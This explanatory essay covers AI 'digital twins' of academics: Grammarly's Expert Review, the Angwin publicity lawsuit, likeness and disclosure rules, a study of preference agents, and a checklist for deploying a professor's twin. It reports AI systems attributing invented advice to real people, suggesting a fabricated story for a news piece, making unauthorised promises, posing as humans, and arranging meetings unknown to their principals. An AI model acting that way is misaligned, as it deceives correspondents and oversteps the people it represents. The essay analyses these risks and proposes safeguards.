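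The philosopher John Kaag chose a more restrictive method. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind. As Kaag explains in Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), the software inserts this commentary word for word into its conversations with readers. It can quote Kaag at the wrong moment, but it shouldn't attribute a new opinion to him. But the 30 hours cover only one book, and a reader may ask about something Kaag never discussed.

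Teachers' experiences have been mixed. Ghosh says the aim is to help founders prepare, leaving live meetings for questions that need human judgement. Lou Shipley, another Harvard lecturer, teaches more than 500 students a year and offered them his twin for meetings. He told The Straits Times that this "didn't go very well" and that the students actually want to meet him.

Most of the claims of benefit come from people who run these programmes or have twins of their own. Kat Rings, who directs Harvard's programme, says that founders asked for ways to practise before meeting investors. A spokesperson says that 760 people have taken part so far. These statements are evidence of demand, but they don't show that anyone learned more or pitched better. Shipley's remark does at least describe what students did when he offered them a twin.

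To measure the benefit, the school could randomly assign founders to rehearse with a professor's twin, with an equally well-informed but invented investor, or with neither. Investors who didn't know which group each founder was in would then score one real pitch from each. Comparing the twin group with the group that didn't rehearse would measure the value of practice, while comparing it with the invented-investor group would measure what the real professor's identity adds, which is what matters when deciding whether to copy a real person.

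### Advice under borrowed names

Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, launched a feature called Expert Review in August 2025 for customers paying $12 a month. According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the software first displayed a message that it was reading the text and finding experts. It then displayed "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and placed comments beside particular passages under the name of Angwin, an investigative journalist. One comment was "Lead with personal stake". Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired by" her, and a button inserted sample text.

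The other names included the novelist Stephen King, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the late feminist author bell hooks and less famous academics, some of whom had recently died. A disclaimer denied any affiliation or endorsement.

The feature seems to have used very little information about each person. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said in an interview that the names came from popular language models. A model would recommend people suited to comment on a text, then use their best-known works to produce feedback. *Sloppelgängers* (2026), an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, reports that the software attributed advice about urgent, emotional headlines to Nilay Patel, an editor who said he had never given such advice in over 15 years. It also produced tips from "Stephen King" for meaningless placeholder text. By the test suggested earlier for professors' letters, this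 advice shows little competence, because it would fit almost any article.

The simulated Angwin suggested replacing a factual opening sentence with a story about an invented patient called Laura, and offered to insert it. Publishing that story as news would have been fabrication, which could have ended a career.

People also had trouble finding out whether the software was using their names. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes Kaitlyn Tiffany, a journalist at The Atlantic, who submitted many of her own articles to try to get the software to simulate her, but it kept choosing other people. Superhuman first responded to criticism by offering an email address where experts could ask to be removed, but that helps only those who know they are included. Angwin learned that she was included from another journalist's report on 9 March 2026.

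On 11 March, Mehrotra announced that the company was disabling the feature. *The inadequacy of Grammarly’s apology* reproduces his statement, in which he apologises and promises experts "real control" over how the company represents them. He later described a marketplace where experts could build their own agents and keep 70% of the revenue. This plan would include the experts' consent but require them to build the agents themselves.

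### The lawsuit

The same day, Angwin filed a suit with four claims in federal court in New York, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the feature had used without consent.

| Claim | What Angwin has to show |
|---|---|
| California common law | Superhuman used her identity to its advantage, without consent, and injured her |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | It knowingly used her name in a product, or to sell one, without prior consent |
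| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | It used her name in New York for advertising or trade, without written consent |
| Unjust enrichment | It gained at her expense and could not fairly keep the gain |

The injuries she alleges include losing control of her name and receiving no payment. She also argues that a student who got a bad grade after following the advice might blame her. She wants damages, the return of profits and an order against further use.

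Mehrotra says that the claims have no merit. He points out that the company announced the withdrawal before she sued, that few people used the feature, and that its labels said "inspired by". In his interview, he called the idea that it impersonated anyone "quite a big stretch". These points might reduce the damages, but none of the four claims requires impersonation. Section 50 prohibits a company from using someone's name for trade without written consent.

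A better defence would be that the names showed where ideas came from. J.W. Brewer, commenting on Language Log, argues that a company could legally sell software that edits by the rules in Strunk and White's style guide, and say so, without paying their heirs. Nobody owns a writing rule, but Expert Review is harder to defend in this way because it attached specific new advice to a person who had never given it. Kaag also objects that the names were there to make the feedback seem more credible.

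The nationwide class may also be a weakness in the case. Angwin applies California law to people across the country because Superhuman designed the feature there, but most courts apply the law of the state where the copied person lives (Schneider, 2026, *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*). If the judge does the same, the class might have to split into groups under different state laws. This would affect New Yorkers' claims under New York law less.

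An earlier case in the same court helps Angwin somewhat. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), two voice actors sued a company that they accused of selling AI clones of their voices. In July 2025, the judge let their claims under sections 50 and 51 proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's summary (2025). He dismissed the copyright claims over the cloned voices because the new recordings imitated the originals without reproducing them. A letter from a simulated professor could be in a similar position, since it can imitate the real one without copying any sentence she wrote. However, the ruling came at an early stage and did not decide whether the company was liable.

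No court has yet decided whether Expert Review was legal. Judge John G. Koeltl is hearing Angwin's case. As of June 2026, Law360's page for the case, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed nothing after the filing, and there seem to be no reports of a ruling or settlement since.

### Rules on likeness and disclosure

Simulating an academic raises two separate legal questions: whether the academic agreed to the use of their identity, and whether the recipient knows a machine is answering. In the United States, state law mostly governs the use of someone's identity. The European Union's AI Act covers disclosure.

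| Rule | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent | More than a century old |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | Knowingly using a name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products, or to advertise or sell them, without prior consent | 1971, with changes from 1 January 2026 |
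| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | AI clones of a person's voice | 2024 |
| New York's amendment | Digital replicas of dead performers, and disclosure of synthetic performers in advertising | December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026, under the Act as adopted |
| NO FAKES Act, a proposed US federal law | Digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance without consent | Not passed as of March 2026 |

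Schneider explains that California's change allows courts to order a company to stop, and extends "voice" and "likeness" to AI-generated copies. California also protects uses that add significant creative elements to someone's identity. New York has no such exception for advertising or trade, so a company needs written consent. News, commentary and satire generally fall outside New York's rule, which probably leaves room for many research uses.

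Angwin, in an article excerpted by FlowingData (2026), notes that some state laws cover only advertising and others all commercial uses, and that some protect only celebrities. She considers the proposed NO FAKES Act too narrow. Its definition of a replica covers voice and visual likeness, so it would not cover written advice under someone's name. New York's section 50 covers names, but only those of living people, so it would not protect the dead professors in Expert Review.

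The EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for telling people they are dealing with an AI system. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, so a university that builds its own twins would probably count as one. The Act also requires those who use AI to make realistic fake images, audio or video of real people to disclose it, which would matter for an avatar with a professor's face. If a professor reads and sends every draft herself, the student is arguably corresponding with her, and the duty to disclose an AI system may not apply. The EU has been revising parts of the Act's timetable, so a builder should check the current version.

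Consent from the person being simulated and disclosure to the people who talk to the simulation are separate requirements. A professor who secretly lets a twin answer her email has consented to the use of her identity, but the student doesn't know that he is writing to software. Grammarly lacked the experts' consent, and even a clear disclaimer would not have fixed that.

### Helping to build a twin can make it seem better than it is

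Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, found a problem with asking people to help build and test their own twins, which seems a good safeguard because they know their own views best. Twelve people in the UK helped design agents to represent their preferences about household energy, such as when to charge an electric car.

Each participant first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and attitudes. GPT-5 turned the answers into a description addressed to the agent as "you". In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description, answered three hypothetical questions about energy and then read the agent's answers. If their answers differed substantially, the software added the participant's comments to the description and the agent answered again.

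Afterwards, participants and agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios. The participants did not see their agents' answers. Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

The new answers were less reassuring. Some agents took the same side as their participant in every scenario, but at least one almost always took the opposite side. The agents never chose "neither", although people sometimes did, and they expressed strong views more often than people did. On numerical questions, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale.

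The agents did worst on a proposal to slow car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its participant took opposite sides, it was the agent that supported the proposal. Participants worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents wrote about benefits to the electricity grid. The interviews had not covered cars, so the agents relied on general principles. A professor's twin might do the same with a question her interviews never covered, such as whether a student could take a year off to care for a parent.

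Correcting an agent could also create new errors. One participant opposed cheaper energy tariffs for struggling households, and the agent's description recorded this. When a related proposal came up later, the agent opposed it but the participant was neutral.

Fell suggests several reasons why participants trusted their agents so much. The interview usually ended with a good answer, because the agent could try again after a bad one. People also tend to accept general statements as descriptions of themselves, and to value things they helped to make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own, so the agreement came partly from people moving towards the agent's view. One participant had supported a rule encouraging struggling households to use power at certain times. When the agent pointed out how hard this could be for those households, the participant said that it had captured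 "everything that I would want".

The study can't show that taking part caused the trust, because it had no comparison group of people whose agents were built without their help. It is also small. People's answers to unfamiliar questions can change from week to week, so Fell doesn't treat the later survey as a perfect record of what participants wanted. The agents' tendency to resemble one another is harder to dismiss, and no participant could have noticed it from a single agent.

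Teachers may have a similar experience with their twins. Adam Dorrell, who runs a software company, trained a twin on about two million words of his own material and thought the result was like magic. But The Straits Times reports that he then had much the same experience as Shipley. Harvard's teachers also helped test their twins, so their approval is weak evidence that the twins answer as they would.

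A professor's approval of her twin is more informative if she answers a set of new letters before she sees the twin's replies. She should not use those letters to improve the twin, because they would then no longer test how it answers letters it wasn't built on. A department with several twins should have one person compare them all, because a professor who sees only her own twin could not tell that they all welcome nearly every applicant.

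### Who bears the harm

The person being copied can end up responsible for words she never wrote. Angwin's complaint is about reputation, but a professor's twin can also make commitments. If a simulated Dr. Holm offers someone a place, the real Dr. Holm has to turn him down or find money she doesn't have. Her consent to the twin doesn't prevent this, because she agreed to let it answer her email, not to every promise it might make.

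Rare mistakes happen more often when more people talk to a twin. The chatbot of Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, holds about 100 conversations a day. At that rate, an error that occurs in one of every thousand conversations would happen about every ten days.

The correspondent may trust the reply too much. The tests with friends and strangers found that strangers are poor at recognising a simulation, so an applicant can't be expected to notice one. Much of the value of a professor's letter also comes from her standing behind it. Kian Katanforoosh, a Stanford lecturer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, points out that today's AI cannot stake its own reputation. If a twin wrongly tells an applicant that his plan is sound, the professor may not know that he asked, and he may not know whom to hold responsible.

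Professors can be deceived as well. Documented cases of AI agents writing to academics under an invented human identity are hard to find, but people have done it successfully. The fictional students in the experiments on paywalled papers and data received thousands of replies. Their emails followed fixed templates, whereas a language model could write each professor a different email about her latest article, which would be much harder to recognise as a mass mailing. If professors also use twins, an applicant's agent and a professor's twin could agree on a meeting that neither person knows about.

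An academic's email archive also contains messages from students, colleagues and referees, who wrote to her and not to her software. Suppose a student once explained a missed deadline by describing an illness. When a new student asks about extensions, the system could retrieve that message and the model might repeat it. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the financial company Circle, built his twin partly from internal communications and opened it to more than 1,000 employees. The Straits Times reports no leak, but such a system needs protection against one.

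Likeness laws don't help much here, because the harm comes from revealing someone's private information rather than from selling their name. Fell's precautions are a better model. The study allowed only one AI service to process the data, under terms that ruled out training on it, and released no survey, interview or agent data. Participants still chose to add details about their health, politics and past homelessness. A builder working from email should use only the professor's own side, remove quoted messages, and leave out references and anything about health. Her replies may still reveal what someone told her, so a person should check them.

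Applicants face a different risk if a twin decides whom to encourage. The gatekeeping study found that large and small models favoured requesters from different countries, so an applicant's chances could depend on which model a professor happens to use. They could also become the same everywhere. Suppose he writes to ten professors, and each would independently encourage him with a probability of 30%. The chance that at least one does is

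1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

If all ten used the same model and it always reached the same verdict, his chance would be only 30%. The actual difference would be smaller, because real professors often agree and their twins would have different descriptions. But an applicant with an unusual background depends especially on finding one professor who disagrees with the rest.

Courts are considering a similar problem in hiring. In a California case, job applicants allege that AI tools made by the software company Workday discriminated against them. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2023), Workday failed in July 2026 to get permission for an immediate appeal against a ruling that lets applicants bring disparate impact claims under federal law on age bias. These are claims that a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The ruling does not establish that the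 tools discriminated, and it concerns jobs rather than doctoral places. Still, a university that lets twins sort applicants should record the twins' decisions so that it can check for such an effect.

### The case for allowing twins

None of this rules out twins of professors, and the best argument for them is access. Harvard's course costs $699, compared with more than $84,000 for a year at the business school, and the school says it wants to reach people who may never study there. The course isn't equivalent to the degree, but without it many founders would realistically have no contact with these teachers.

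Most of the academics who opened the emailed requests for papers ignored them, and an automatic reply with the right link would have been more useful than no reply. A twin could also tell applicants within seconds that a professor has no funding this year, which would save them weeks of waiting.

Rehearsing with a twin is valuable because an applicant can make a bad pitch several times without the real professor hearing it. Elise Bates, who manages Harvard's programme, likes that founders can practise with little at stake before they meet a real investor. Twins also save professors time, particularly those with hundreds of students and few office hours.

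A professor also has some right to decide how her name is used. Dara Ladjevardian, whose company Delphi makes twins, compares them to books, as another way to experience someone's mind. The comparison supports letting people publish a twin, but an author approves a book's sentences before anyone reads them. Kaag's recorded commentary is closer to a book in this respect than a chatbot that writes new answers is.

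Most of these benefits don't require the student to believe that the professor wrote the reply, or the twin to make promises. A student can still practice when he knows he is talking to software, and a correct date is just as useful from a machine. Telling students that they are talking to a twin and limiting what it may decide would therefore prevent many of the harms with little loss of access or practice. The professor would still have to make the decisions herself, which would take some of her time.

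An invented professor is often enough for rehearsal. A real professor's twin is more useful when a student is preparing to meet that professor, or when her published ideas are the subject. In both cases, she should decide whether the twin exists.

### Before the first reply goes out

Testing a twin can't replace having a person check the commitments it makes. Suppose a twin makes an unauthorised promise in one letter out of 200. A test with 20 letters has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.995²⁰). If the twin then answers 300 letters in a year, the chance that it makes at least one such promise is about 78% (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰).

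Telling the model in its prompt not to make promises isn't enough either, because it may not follow the instruction. The program should send a reply without review only if the question is on an approved list and the professor has already checked the text of the answer. It should hold every other draft until she has read it. Refusals need her approval as much as offers do, because an applicant whom the twin wrongly turns away will probably never write again, and the professor won't find out about the mistake.

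This checklist uses Dr. Holm's correspondence as the example.

| Before launch | What to settle | For Dr. Holm |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Get written permission that names the source material, the uses, the audience, any payment and an end date. Make sure that refusing has no penalty. | She allows replies to prospective students for one year, built only from her own side of the correspondence. Her department may not use the twin for anything else. |
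| Disclosure | Put it in the first line of every automatic reply, and state whether the professor has read the message. | "This is an automated reply. Karin Holm has not read your email." |
| Scope | List the questions that the twin may answer and where the others go. Do not let it rank or reject applicants. | It may send deadlines, links to papers and her current funding status. Questions about a student's own plan go to her. |
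| Human sign-off on commitments | Have the program hold any draft about places, money, references, meetings or refusals until the professor approves it. | She reads the held drafts on Fridays, and the twin tells students when to expect an answer. |
| Correction | Keep a log, name a person who handles complaints, and decide how to reach everyone who received a wrong answer. | If the funding status was wrong for a week, a department administrator writes to every applicant who received it. |
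| Withdrawal | Let the professor stop the twin at once. Decide in advance who deletes the archive, the index and any fine-tuned model, and what happens if she leaves or dies. | She can switch it off herself. The university deletes all the files within 30 days and does not keep the twin running after she leaves. |
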